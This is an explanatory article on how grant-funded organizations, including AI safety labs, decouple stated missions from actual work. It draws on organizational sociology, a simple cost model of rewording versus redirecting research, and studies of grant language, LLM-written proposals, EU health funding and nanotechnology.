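# Decoupling of stated missions from actual work in grant-funded organizations

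## What decoupling is and where the idea came from

In the sociology of organizations, decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organization formally says or adopts and what it does or achieves. The sociologists who developed the standard version of the idea were thinking mostly of schools and hospitals. The idea also applies to grant-funded organizations, because they have to keep describing their work to people who are not there to see it.

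In an invented example, a university lab of eight people studies robustness, meaning whether an AI model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile. The lab has planned its experiments for the next two years, but its funding is running out. A foundation publishes a call for proposals on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. The director submits a proposal with the same experiments in the same order, but the first page now explains that a model that fails on strange inputs might one day fail while running a power grid. The lab also adds a sentence about catastrophic risk to its website. The foundation funds the proposal, and the lab runs the experiments it had already planned.

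Grants of this sort follow a cycle of call, proposal, award, report and renewal, and the foundation sees something different at each stage. When it writes the call, it knows what it wants but little about who will answer. The proposal includes a plan, a budget, CVs and the lab's past papers, so the foundation can judge the lab's competence fairly well but can hardly judge its intentions. At the award, the two sides sign an agreement with a stated purpose and payment dates. During the next year or more of work, the foundation sees only what the lab publishes or mentions in conversation. The lab itself then writes the report, which lists papers, hires and spending. At renewal, the foundation has that report, the lab's reputation and a new proposal to judge by.

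This can happen without anyone lying. But the foundation never learns what the lab would have done without the grant, so it can't tell whether the lab changed its work or only its first page.

### Meyer and Rowan's argument

The standard account comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which separates an organization's formal structure from its daily work. Formal structure is the chart of offices, positions and programs, plus the goals and policies that link them. The usual theory, which goes back to Max Weber, was that organizations have formal structures because large and complicated work needs coordination, and that well-coordinated organizations outcompete others. But researchers kept finding rules that people broke, decisions that nobody carried out, and evaluation too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure does so little to steer the work, it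 is unclear why nearly every organization has one.

Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations adopt structures because the society around them thinks a proper organization has them. They call such beliefs myths, meaning rules about the right means to an end that people take for granted, whether or not anyone has checked that the means work. A myth in this sense need not be false. One of their examples is a firm that attaches econometric analyses to its plans. Even if nobody reads or believes the analyses, investors find the plans more credible, and managers can show that they were prudent if the plans fail. An organization that leaves out the expected elements looks negligent even if it works well. Adopting them gives it legitimacy, which brings in resources and improves its chances of survival.

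The theory applies directly to grant proposals because it treats vocabulary as part of an organization's structure. Meyer and Rowan write, "Affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services." When an organization states its goal in accepted terms, outsiders tend to assume that it pursues the accepted goal, and they are more willing to fund it.

Adopting these structures then creates conflicts. Some of them are expensive. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige and perhaps research grants, but it gets less teaching for its money. General rules also fit particular cases badly, as when a government curriculum does not suit the students in a given class. And because the rules come from different parts of society, they contradict each other, so an organization that adopts them all ends up with programs that have overlapping, conflicting responsibilities.

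An organization whose formal structure does not suit its work could refuse the ceremonial requirements, but it would lose the support that comes with meeting them. It could conform rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but it needs to deal with them to get anything done. It could admit the mismatch or promise to reform, but either would concede that its present structure is not legitimate. Meyer and Rowan think the stable solution is decoupling, which means keeping both the structure and the work but loosening the connection between them. They argue that keeping the two closely aligned "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". In a decoupled organization, managers hand the work to professionals and do not look closely. Goals become vague, or shift to things the organization can be sure of doing, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Data on results disappear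 from view, and staff solve practical problems informally, against the rules if necessary.

Meyer and Rowan use a "logic of confidence" to explain why such an organization does not fall apart or lose its backers. People inside and outside it assume that everyone is doing their job in good faith, and they protect that assumption by avoiding awkward subjects, keeping quiet about some of what they know and overlooking anomalies. Trustees, accreditors and government agencies accept credentials and ambiguous goals at face value because a settled relationship is more predictable than one that rests on inspection. Inspection is also insulting, since it implies that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest. A program officer who asked to see the invented lab's notebooks would learn something, but would also signal distrust of a group that the foundation had just praised in public.

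The confidence also has real effects, since people who have publicly committed to an organization's goals often work hard behind the scenes to keep it running. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations do more or less good overall.

Meyer and Rowan's paper presents a theory with illustrations but no measurements of its own. It sets out six propositions and suggests ways to test them, including an experiment on whether banks lend more to firms that attach econometric projections to their plans. It also deals mostly with a diffuse environment of laws, professions and public opinion, whereas a single foundation can ask questions, read the papers and stop paying. How far the argument applies to grant-funded organizations probably depends on how hard their work is to judge. Meyer and Rowan group research and development units with schools, among organizations whose methods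 are uncertain and whose outputs are difficult to appraise. Research meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened must be among the hardest work to judge.

### Two gaps: policy and practice, means and ends

Early researchers of decoupling mostly looked for organizations that adopted a policy but did not carry it out. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that this focus had led researchers to overlook a second kind of decoupling, between means and ends, which they consider more common today and more consequential.

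Policy-practice decoupling means that an organization adopts a policy, plan or goal on paper but does not follow it in daily work. Suppose the invented lab promised in its proposal to rank its projects every quarter by relevance to catastrophic risk and to drop the lowest. The ranking procedure is in a shared document that nobody has opened since the award.

In means-ends decoupling, the organization does what its policy says, but the activity has little or no known link to the goal. Suppose instead that the lab holds its quarterly reviews and drops two projects. It builds the test it promised, which measures whether models still refuse dangerous requests when the wording is disguised, and it publishes on time. An auditor who compared the proposal with the work would find nothing wrong. But nobody, including the lab, knows whether a better score on the test makes a catastrophe less likely.

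Someone with enough access to the lab could spot the first gap in an afternoon, but even honest people looking for the second might miss it for years.

Outside pressure can turn policy-practice decoupling into means-ends decoupling. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) describes how this happens, based on a systematic review of the research. An organization first adopts a policy for show. When monitoring increases, it puts real effort into carrying the policy out, but it may still miss the goal. One of the paper's examples is the British police service, which adopted part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts. Similarly, if a foundation checks more closely whether grantees do what they promised, the grantees may carry out their plans and still miss their goals. The foundation may then face the problems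 that Bromley and Powell associate with means-ends decoupling, such as perpetual reform and resources diverted from core goals.

### Fraud, mission drift and selection

Fraud, roughly, requires a statement that its maker knows is false and that causes someone else a loss. It would be fraud for the lab to bill the foundation for a researcher who had left, or to report experiments it never ran. Putting a hopeful first page on top of existing plans usually isn't fraud, since the director may well believe it. Meyer and Rowan call the confidence and good faith that ceremony produces "in no way fraudulent".

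Later fieldwork supports them in part. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When firms responded locally, without coordination across the company, the response could be intentional or could emerge without anyone planning it. The study covered corporations rather than grant-funded organizations, but the same caution applies to both, because a gap alone does not show whether anyone meant to deceive. If the director never meant to hold the quarterly reviews and promised them only to win the money, the case is at least close to fraud.

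In mission drift, the work itself changes to follow the money. The lab gives up robustness and starts testing for biological weapons risk because funders are calling for proposals on that. The complaint about drift is that grants change the work too much, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint about policy-practice decoupling, that they change it too little. Sociologists before Meyer and Rowan called something similar "goal displacement". Meyer and Rowan thought that picture misleading because organizations also shape the environments they depend on. School administrators, for instance, try to get their new programs written into government requirements. Similarly, the lab's director might persuade the foundation to name robustness in its next call, and then the lab would not have to change what it says or does.

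Selection is the easiest possibility to overlook. The foundation reads a hundred proposals and picks the labs that were already doing what it wanted. Their stated missions match their work, but nobody has changed anything. An outsider who sees only the list of grantees could think the foundation had changed the direction of a whole field.

| | The work stays the same | The work changes |
|---|---|---|
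| **The words stay the same** | Selection, if the funder chose the group for what it already did | Unannounced redirection, including mission drift behind an old mission statement |
| **The words change** | Rewording, and also policy-practice decoupling if the group promised different work | Redirection that the group announces, whether or not it is mission drift |

Rewording here means describing existing or already intended work in the funder's vocabulary, and redirection means a real change in an organization's questions, methods, staff time or outputs. Rewording does not always create a gap between the stated mission and the actual work. If robustness research does reduce catastrophic risk, the lab's new first page describes its old experiments accurately, and possibly better than the lab did before. Means-ends decoupling concerns what the work achieves, so it can occur in any of the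 four cells and has no cell of its own. "The same" also has to mean the same as it would have been without the grant, since labs often revise their plans for reasons unrelated to funders.

### Who pays for AI safety work

Most philanthropic money for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, has come from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They give through Good Ventures, a foundation that has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. They work with Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker and adviser they co-founded, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, overwhelmingly from the couple's fortune, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). AI is one of about a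 dozen causes that Coefficient funds. The largest recent commitment is to global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced new money that brings the total for programs recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell to $4.5 billion over three years.

Estimates of Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety philanthropy are rough and quickly go out of date. It spent about $73 million on the field in 2022, which probably made it the largest such funder in the world, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, Benjamin Todd (2024) put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic funding at more than half and said the groups it supports often get 80 percent of their money from it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025)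 gives no percentage but acknowledges that the two organizations provide "a concentrated share" of the total. It also says that many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want to keep any single source to a minority of their funding.

The newest figures are in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of funders from mid-2026. It lists $400 million from Coefficient in 2025, or 72 percent of the total listed donations of about $554 million. That share is uncertain because some money appears in two rows, many entries are guesses, and the Coefficient figure counts only public grants from two of its funds. "Well over half" is about as precise as the evidence allows, and it covers only philanthropy, not spending by governments and AI companies.

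The same list puts Coefficient at $1 billion for 2026, with its share at about 56 percent because other funders are growing faster. Coefficient's own staff forecast the same amount in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). But TNW reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion this year across all causes, half of it to GiveWell's recommendations. Together, these figures would leave almost nothing for animal welfare, biosecurity and other causes, so at least one of them must be imprecise.

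The share may well keep falling. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. It is unclear how much of that money will go to AI safety.

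Not all of Coefficient's grants follow the cycle of the invented lab. Its staff describe a mix of proposals, renewals for past grantees, and entirely new groups. They say that the grant investigator sometimes steers and reshapes proposals, and that Coefficient starts new groups by picking a gap in the field and recruiting a founder to fill it. Some of the funder's vocabulary in a reshaped proposal may therefore come from the funder, and a new group has no earlier project to reword.

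## Why rewording a project is cheaper than redirecting it

When a group with an existing project sees a funding call for slightly different work, it can change either its proposal or its research. Rewriting the proposal takes a few days, while new research may require new equipment, new staff and a year with few publications. A small model shows when that difference in cost determines which one the group changes. The numbers are made up for illustration, and money is in thousands of dollars.

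### A model of the choice

Suppose the invented robustness lab can reword its existing project at cost w or redirect it at cost r. The grant is worth G. The lab wins it with probability p1 if it rewords and p2 if it redirects. If the lab wins after only rewording, the foundation finds out with probability d, and the lab then loses L, which could be the rest of the grant, the next grant or both. On average, rewording earns the lab

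p1·G − w − p1·d·L

and redirecting earns it

p2·G − r.

Suppose G and L are both 500, w is 5, r is 100, p1 is 0.30 and p2 is 0.35. The value of p2 is higher because reviewers can probably sometimes tell who really works on the topic. Redirecting is then worth 0.35 × 500 − 100 = 75, and rewording is worth 145 − 150d. The two are equal when d is 70/150, or about 0.47. The lab therefore does better by rewording unless the foundation would catch it nearly half the time.

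In general, the break-even value of d is ((p1 − p2)·G + r − w) / (p1·L). Some of the inputs matter much more than others:

| Change to the example | Rewording pays until d reaches |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.47 |
| Rewording is free (w = 0) | 0.50 |
| Redirecting costs 30 | 0 |
| Redirecting costs 150 | 0.80 |
| The lab loses only half as much when caught (L = 250) | 0.93 |
| The grant and the loss both double (G = L = 1,000) | 0.15 |
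| The lab pays r only if it wins | 0.03 |

The last row depends on when the lab pays for redirection. In the basic version it pays whether or not it wins the grant, as it would if reviewers wanted preliminary results on the new topic. If it can instead promise the new work and start after the money arrives, redirecting is worth 0.35 × (500 − 100) = 140, almost as much as rewording. But once the lab has the grant, it saves 100 by carrying on as before and risks an average loss of 500d, so it has a financial reason to redirect only if d is above 0.2. Below that, the likely result is policy-practice decoupling, even if the director made the promise sincerely.

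The model leaves out several factors. Some directors wouldn't send a misleading proposal at any value of d. A lab known for repackaging old work may lose money from more than one funder. If the staff come to believe in the new goal, r falls, and it could be negative if they already wanted to change topic. If the new first page is accurate, the foundation has no deception to detect. The lab could also redirect a third of its work, or not apply.

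### What it takes to move a scientist

The best evidence on r comes from biomedicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. In open NIH competitions, scientists can propose almost anything within the agency's broad mission. But the NIH also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for stated topics. Staff told Myers they use these requests partly to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants.

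Myers measured how close each call was to each scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that scores two documents as similar if they share many terms, especially rare ones. He did this for 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, then estimated how the chance of applying rose with the closeness of the call and with the money on offer. The estimates compare each scientist's choices across calls and adjust for the number of rivals a scientist should expect, since more money also attracts more competitors. The ratio of the two effects gives the amount of extra money needed to offset a given drop in closeness.

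Scientists would give up about a fourfold increase in funding to avoid moving one standard deviation further from their past work. An abstract of the paper, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), put that at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small step. Myers gives the example of a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, whose possible next projects include a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. All of them are still virology. Closeness also mattered far more than money in the raw data. The effect of being in the top percentile of similarity to a call was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

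The $1 million can't simply replace r in the example because it isn't an actual bill. It includes equipment, which in biomedicine often costs over $100,000 per item, but also expertise that is hard to transfer and attachment to a subject. An AI lab that can run new experiments on the same computers may find it easier to switch subjects. Still, redirecting can lose money even when r is far below $1 million. In the example, the lab loses money on average by redirecting once r passes 175, so it can only reword the project or stay out.

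Most of the scientists in Myers's data did not apply to the calls. For the average pairing of a scientist with a call, the chance of an application was about 5 in 10,000. Scientists could ignore a call because they could still apply to the open competition. A lab whose field has one main funder has fewer alternatives, and so more reason to reword its project.

Myers may also have underestimated the cost of real redirection, because the analysis of who applies can't distinguish scientists who reword old work to fit a distant call from those who are willing to change topics. Targeted calls may still be worth the extra cost, since Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued these grants.

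### Whether wording wins grants

The ideal test of whether a proposal's wording affects its funding would give reviewers two versions of the same proposal, one in the applicant's words and one in the funder's. The largest studies use an easier method, counting promotional words such as "unique" and "revolutionary" in real proposals and comparing the counts with the funding decisions.

In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, as well as 2,649 proposals to the NIH and 561 to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) from one university. The samples included rejected proposals, which researchers rarely get to see. The team measured the percentage of words in each proposal that appeared in a dictionary of 139 promotional words. In the Novo Nordisk proposals,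 each additional percentage point was associated with about 46 percent higher odds of funding, after adjusting for the applicant's record and other factors. The predicted chance of funding rose from 11 to 21 percent across the range of promotional language. The NIH and NSF proposals showed a similar pattern.

*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same result for over 11,000 biomedical proposals, with odds ratios of 1.47 at Novo Nordisk and 1.51 at the NIH. The two teams share most of their members and used data from the same funders, so this provides little independent confirmation.

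The effect is also smaller than it sounds. Promotional words make up about 1 percent of a typical proposal, so adding one percentage point means doubling them. In Qiu and colleagues' data, funded Novo Nordisk proposals averaged 1.02 percent and unfunded ones 0.98 percent, a difference of two words in a 5,000-word proposal. A more typical change of one standard deviation, 0.4 points, would raise a 17.4 percent chance of funding to a little under 20 percent. If the words cause the difference, an afternoon of editing would add roughly $10,000 to the expected value of applying for a $500,000 grant.

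Reviewers who favored proposals with more promotional words may have been responding to better ideas rather than to the words themselves. Peng and colleagues found that these proposals also combined earlier research in more unusual ways and led to papers in more highly cited journals. When the team replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms, software rated the proposals as less positive in tone, but no reviewer scored the altered versions.

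These results are also hard to apply to rewording because "unprecedented" promotes a project, while "catastrophic risk" ties it to a particular funder's goal, and an applicant can use either without the other. The studies make it plausible that wording affects p1 a little, but they don't measure what the invented lab gained from its new first page.

Any advantage from promotional words may also shrink as more applicants use them. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of successful NIH applications from 1985 to 2020 in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* and found that 130 promotional adjectives had become more common. Applicants may then need such words just to keep up, much as Meyer and Rowan's firms needed their econometric analyses.

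Some applicants pay professionals to word their proposals. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), Heimo Müller, who has spent almost four decades applying for grants and judging them, describes an industry of these writers in Europe. He reports that some firms advertise success rates of 65 percent in one European Union program, about three times the average. But these firms can choose their clients, so the figure doesn't show how much their writing adds.

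### What language models do to proposals

With language models, tailoring a proposal takes almost no effort. This hardly changes the lab's decision in the model, because w was already small. It affects the foundation more, because a well-fitted proposal used to be some evidence that the applicant knew the subject and cared about it. A lab that already worked on catastrophic risk could write a convincing page about it in an hour, while an outsider had to read for a week first.

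Applicants now widely use language models to write proposals. In companies' applications to the Horizon Europe research program, machine-assisted writing rose sharply after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and around 40 percent of abstracts eventually showed signs of it, according to *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026), a European Commission working paper. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) searched 221,425 funded abstracts from the NIH, the NSF and UK Research and Innovation for words that language models overuse. These words became 27 to 54 percent more frequent, while the length of abstracts and sentences barely changed. Their frequency has recently fallen at two of the three agencies, but that may be because newer models use fewer of them.

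The study most relevant to rewording is *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026). It draws on about 5,700 confidential NIH and NSF proposals from two universities, including rejected ones, and the public records of some 131,000 awards. It compares each investigator's proposals with one another. The more signs of a language model a proposal had, the more it resembled what the agency had funded the year before, but it was no less similar to the investigator's own earlier proposals.

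That is what we would expect to see if scientists reworded their proposals to suit the funder without changing their research. Qian and colleagues think the ideas changed too. When they had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the new versions were about as distinctive as the originals, so a change of style alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. But a general rewrite is a weak test of what happens when text is aimed at one funder's priorities. Qian and colleagues also acknowledge that investigators may use language models more for proposals that were conventional from the start.

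At the NIH, proposals that used language models heavily were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those that used them lightly, but the NSF data showed no such link. If the NIH difference were causal, it would be worth 20 in the example, four times the whole cost of rewording. Using language models would then matter to the lab mainly through its effect on p1.

Nobody seems to have tested whether grant proposals have become less informative. The closest evidence comes from freelance programming. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off jobs. Before language models, employers valued an application that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job as much as a $26 lower bid, when bids ran from $30 to $250. This was reasonable because tailoring predicted whether the worker would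 finish the job successfully. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted this. In a simulated market where written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, a theoretical paper about hiring, Qian and Yu (2026) predict that as applicants come to differ more in how well they can manipulate what they submit, the best rule for an employer comes closer to selecting on observable qualifications and work history alone. Grant reviewers are better placed than these employers because they can read an applicant's past papers. A foundation that followed the same rule would make rewording nearly useless, since a new first page can't change old papers. It would also tend to select groups already in the field, which would be hard on newcomers.

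Twelve research funders in six countries received 57 percent more applications in 2025 than in 2022, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, a summary of work by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon. They attribute a significant part of the rise to AI. If budgets stayed flat, success rates would fall by more than a third. Applying that drop to both p1 and p2 in the example raises the break-even d from 0.47 to about 0.83, because a lab that redirects its work before applying is then more likely to have done so without getting the grant.

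### How grant terms change the risk of getting caught

No study seems to compare how often grantees reword their projects under different grant terms. The discussion of d below therefore rests mostly on reasoning from the model, with some evidence on the stakes.

The funding terms determine whether a group has made a promise it could be caught breaking. Ginexi explains in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* that the US government funded medical research during the Second World War through contracts, which gave it control over the direction of the work, whereas a funder that gives grants trusts scientists to find the right problems. A project grant lies in between, because the proposal describes particular work that the funder can later compare with what the lab did. Unrestricted support involves no such promise, so d is close to zero. But it gives a group less reason to reword, provided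 that the funder chooses groups for their record. If the funder chooses them for their mission statements, groups still have a strong reason to rewrite them.

Milestones raise d only if the old project would miss them. The lab's existing experiments could fulfill a promise of two papers on robustness, but not a promise to test whether the same failures occur in software that controls a power grid. Since applicants usually propose their own milestones, they can easily pick ones the old project would meet. Müller argues that more detailed criteria and stricter reporting tend to reward skill at presentation, which is a danger here too. Paying in stages also weakens the penalty, because a lab that has already received half the money can lose only the other half. With L at 250, the foundation would have to catch rewording 93 percent of the time to deter it.

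A site visit is a better check because visitors can ask junior staff what they did last month. In the example, if each visit reliably exposed rewording, the foundation could just about remove the incentive to reword by visiting a random half of its grantees. If a lab that was caught also lost its next grant, so that L was 1,000, visiting a random quarter would be enough. Foundations may still hesitate, since inspection signals distrust.

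L becomes large at renewal. Tham (2020) studied NIH-funded labs whose renewals were delayed. Over the two years around the delay, these labs cut spending by more than 20 percent in an average month and by more than 90 percent at the lowest point, mostly by paying less to employees. Labs with other grants made smaller cuts. A lab that depends on one foundation therefore has a lot to lose if it is caught. But a renewal decision deters rewording only if the foundation asks whether the work changed. If the foundation mainly counts good papers, a lab that kept doing what it was good at will look successful.

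Longer grants can make rewording either more or less attractive. They mean fewer renewals, and so fewer chances to catch a reworded project, but they also spread the one-off cost of redirecting the work over more money. If the invented lab's grant and potential loss both double while r stays at 100, rewording is no longer the better choice once d passes 0.15. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Tham and Myers, 2023) quotes several funders who hope that longer grants will lead scientists to take more risks, including the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which moved to seven-year appointments so that scientists could open up new areas.

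## Existing work under new labels in proposals and mission statements

An applicant can usually reword a project without writing anything false, because most research has several possible uses and the applicant chooses which one to mention. The invented lab's experiments on strange inputs are relevant to power grids, hospital scanners and self-driving cars. The director emphasizes power grids in a proposal to a foundation concerned with catastrophe, and could emphasize scanners in a proposal to a health charity a month later.

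The director can also rearrange the proposal by moving an old aim, such as finding out which inputs make a model fail, to the top under the heading "Catastrophic failures". Or the lab can add a work package, a block of tasks with its own staff and deliverables. A short study of grid-control software might use a tenth of the budget and still make the whole proposal fit the call. The lab does redirect that tenth to new work, but readers will overestimate the change if the title and summary mostly describe the new study.

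Some terms are vague enough that a funder and an applicant can interpret them differently. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, a review of research on how policy affects what scientists study, credit Arie Rip with observing that the pursuit of state funding encourages such "umbrella terms". These terms help scientists win support for work that nobody can describe precisely yet, and they can suggest a joint effort that doesn't exist. If a lab promises "resilient AI", a foundation can count the project toward its work on catastrophic risk while the lab carries on as planned. "Grand challenges" is similarly vague, but Kaldewey (2017), in *The Grand Challenges Discourse*, argues that it is more than funding rhetoric because it also appears in funding programs, organizational structures and publishing practices.

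### What scientists report in interviews

*The art of getting funded* (Laudel, 2006) reports interviews with experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made them more dependent on outside money. A companion paper, *The 'quality myth'*, reports interviews with 45 physicists in Germany and 21 in Australia. The physicists had strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to them. These strategies differed between the two countries, which fund physics differently, and between top scientists and the rest. Laudel concluded that the adaptation affects the content of research, including its quality and how innovative it is, so the physicists were changing more than their wording.

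The wider literature also finds both relabeling and real changes in research. According to Gläser and Laudel, "window dressing" plays an important role in winning grants, but funding councils' priorities and selection methods also push researchers toward mainstream, low-risk and applied topics. Morris and Rip (2006), in *Scientists' coping strategies in an evolving research system*, found that British life scientists could soften the effects of policy through their own strategies and compromises. Few studies have looked for changes of topic, and most rely on scientists' own accounts. Scientists may not want to admit that they chose a topic for the money, or may exaggerate the pressure to do so. Interviews can show how scientists reword proposals, but can't measure what share of proposals are reworded.

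Unlike the invented lab, some scientists propose familiar work and spend part of the money on something new. Reviewers favor proposals that build on an applicant's earlier research, so a scientist who wants to change subject may struggle to get a grant for it. Gläser and Laudel cite several studies, including Laudel's, on researchers who "bootleg" money from existing grants to start new work. Frozen Evolution's *Grants and grant reports* repeats a story, which it calls probably only a rumor, that experienced scientists apply for grants for projects that are already more than 75 percent complete and use the money for the next one.

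Whether a funding program changes scientists' work may depend on what other money they have. Gläser and Laudel describe a 1996 study in which Leydesdorff and Gauthier compared how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national priority programs. The Dutch scientists had enough general funding to continue their existing work, so they could add research on the priorities, while the Canadians had to use the new money to maintain what they were already doing. If this holds more widely, funders may redirect research more in groups that can already pay for their existing work.

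A requirement to name an application can also change the research. French law allowed work on human embryonic stem cells only if it was likely to bring significant therapeutic advances. Brunet and Dubois, whose study Gläser and Laudel also discuss, say the law led some researchers to avoid the field and led those who stayed to work more on particular diseases than on fundamental questions. The law covered all such research in France, so scientists could not escape it by changing funders.

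### European and American health research

Another way to look for rewording is to compare what funded projects promised with what they published. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues did this for 26,510 projects in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*. The European Union funds collaborative health research through seven-year programs that invite proposals on set topics, and it has increasingly asked for work closer to patients and health services. The study covers 1,008 projects from the EU's Seventh Framework Programme (FP7, 2008–2014) and 1,216 from Horizon 2020 (2015–2021). The rest came from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds scientists' own ideas, and from three NIH schemes for large or collaborative projects.

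The team sorted the projects into five levels of research. Basic biomedical research covers disease mechanisms and tests of possible treatments in cells and animals. Clinical-therapeutic research tests treatments in patients. The other three are diagnosis and screening, risk factors in populations, and health management and policy. A Naive Bayes classifier, a program that learns from hand-sorted examples which words go with which category, assigned each project to its dominant level. A second classifier did the same for the papers the projects produced.

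On a random sample of projects, the classifier agreed with the experts 82 percent of the time. Agreement was about 95 percent for papers, but the team had trained and checked that classifier on papers chosen because each clearly belonged to one level. It probably does worse on ordinary papers.

| Funding program | Basic biomedical share of projects | Basic biomedical share of papers |
|---|---|---|
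| FP7 health projects | Similar to most other levels | The dominant level |
| Horizon 2020 health projects | Under 5% | Well below FP7, but with a smaller shift than in the projects |
| ERC life sciences, both periods | Over 80% | Over 70% |
| NIH program grants (P01) | 72%, then 67% | The dominant level |

More than a third of Horizon 2020 projects were about health management and policy, and another 30 percent were about diagnosis and screening. The vocabulary of project descriptions shifted accordingly, from words such as "cell" and "mechanism" in FP7 to "policy", "stakeholder" and "guideline" in Horizon Europe, the program after Horizon 2020.

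Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues chart the EU publication shares but don't give percentages. They report that basic biomedical research was the largest of the five categories of papers across all the funding schemes. If that is also true of Horizon 2020 alone, basic research made up at least a fifth of its papers, yet the program described fewer than one project in twenty as basic.

Decoupling is one possible explanation for this. Laboratory scientists may have learned to write about patients and health systems, won the grants, and gone on studying cells. The study can't rule out at least three other explanations.

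One possible explanation is that proposals and papers are different kinds of writing. A project summary tells officials why the work matters, while a paper's abstract tells specialists what the team did, so the same research may look more basic in the paper. ERC papers looked no more basic than ERC projects, which is some evidence against this explanation, but over 80 percent of the projects were already basic, so the papers could not have looked much more basic. A constant difference in style also doesn't easily explain why the projects changed more than the papers between the two programs.

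Publication incentives could also produce the gap. Laboratory findings are easier to publish and help researchers' careers, while a policy project may end in a guideline that never becomes a paper. Each project also got only one label, even if it was a large consortium that included a laboratory team. Suppose 5 out of 100 projects are basic research and publish 20 papers each, while the other 95 publish four each. Basic research would account for 100 of the 480 papers, or 21 percent, even if every project had been described accurately.

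The third explanation is that papers report work begun under earlier grants. A team that won a Horizon 2020 grant in 2015 may have spent the next two years publishing experiments it began under FP7. This overlaps with decoupling, since a team that uses a new grant mainly to finish old experiments has not done much of what it promised. If delay were the main cause, later papers from a program should match the project descriptions better than early ones. The study compares whole programs, so it can't show whether they do.

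Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues favor structural explanations like these, though they acknowledge that applicants write proposals strategically to fit funders' priorities. Their data can't separate rewording from selection, because they compared funding schemes and did not follow individual teams. The EU may have funded different people, so the results are compatible with a lot of rewording or very little. They are better evidence of a change in the research the EU funded, since the papers moved in the same direction as the proposals.

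### How nanotechnology lost its original goal

Relabeling can also change the purpose of a whole field. Eric Drexler's popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described machines that would build things molecule by molecule and could copy themselves, a goal that became known as molecular manufacturing. *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?* (Grodal and O'Mahony, 2017) follows five communities that took up this goal between 1986 and 2005: futurists, government officials, scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers. It finds that the strategies that won their support for the goal also helped to replace it with less ambitious goals.

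Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, describe how the meaning of "nanotechnology" changed over the same two decades. They used interviews, futurist newsletters, congressional hearings and coverage in the press and the journal *Science*. At first, futurists used the word for self-replicating machines that might transform the world or ruin it. Their ideas then spread through popular culture, and scientists began to see their political value. By 2000, when the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the word covered a wide range of research at scales of 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Scientists then recast several existing lines of research as nanotechnology, and the futurists ended up on the margins.

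Existing research came to count as nanotechnology mostly because the definition changed. Very little research aimed at self-replicating machines, but a great deal of chemistry, materials science and electronics already dealt with things under 100 nanometers. Schummer and Baird (2004) observed in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* that some fifteen years earlier, people would have associated ideas about making new materials at this scale with synthetic chemistry or materials science.

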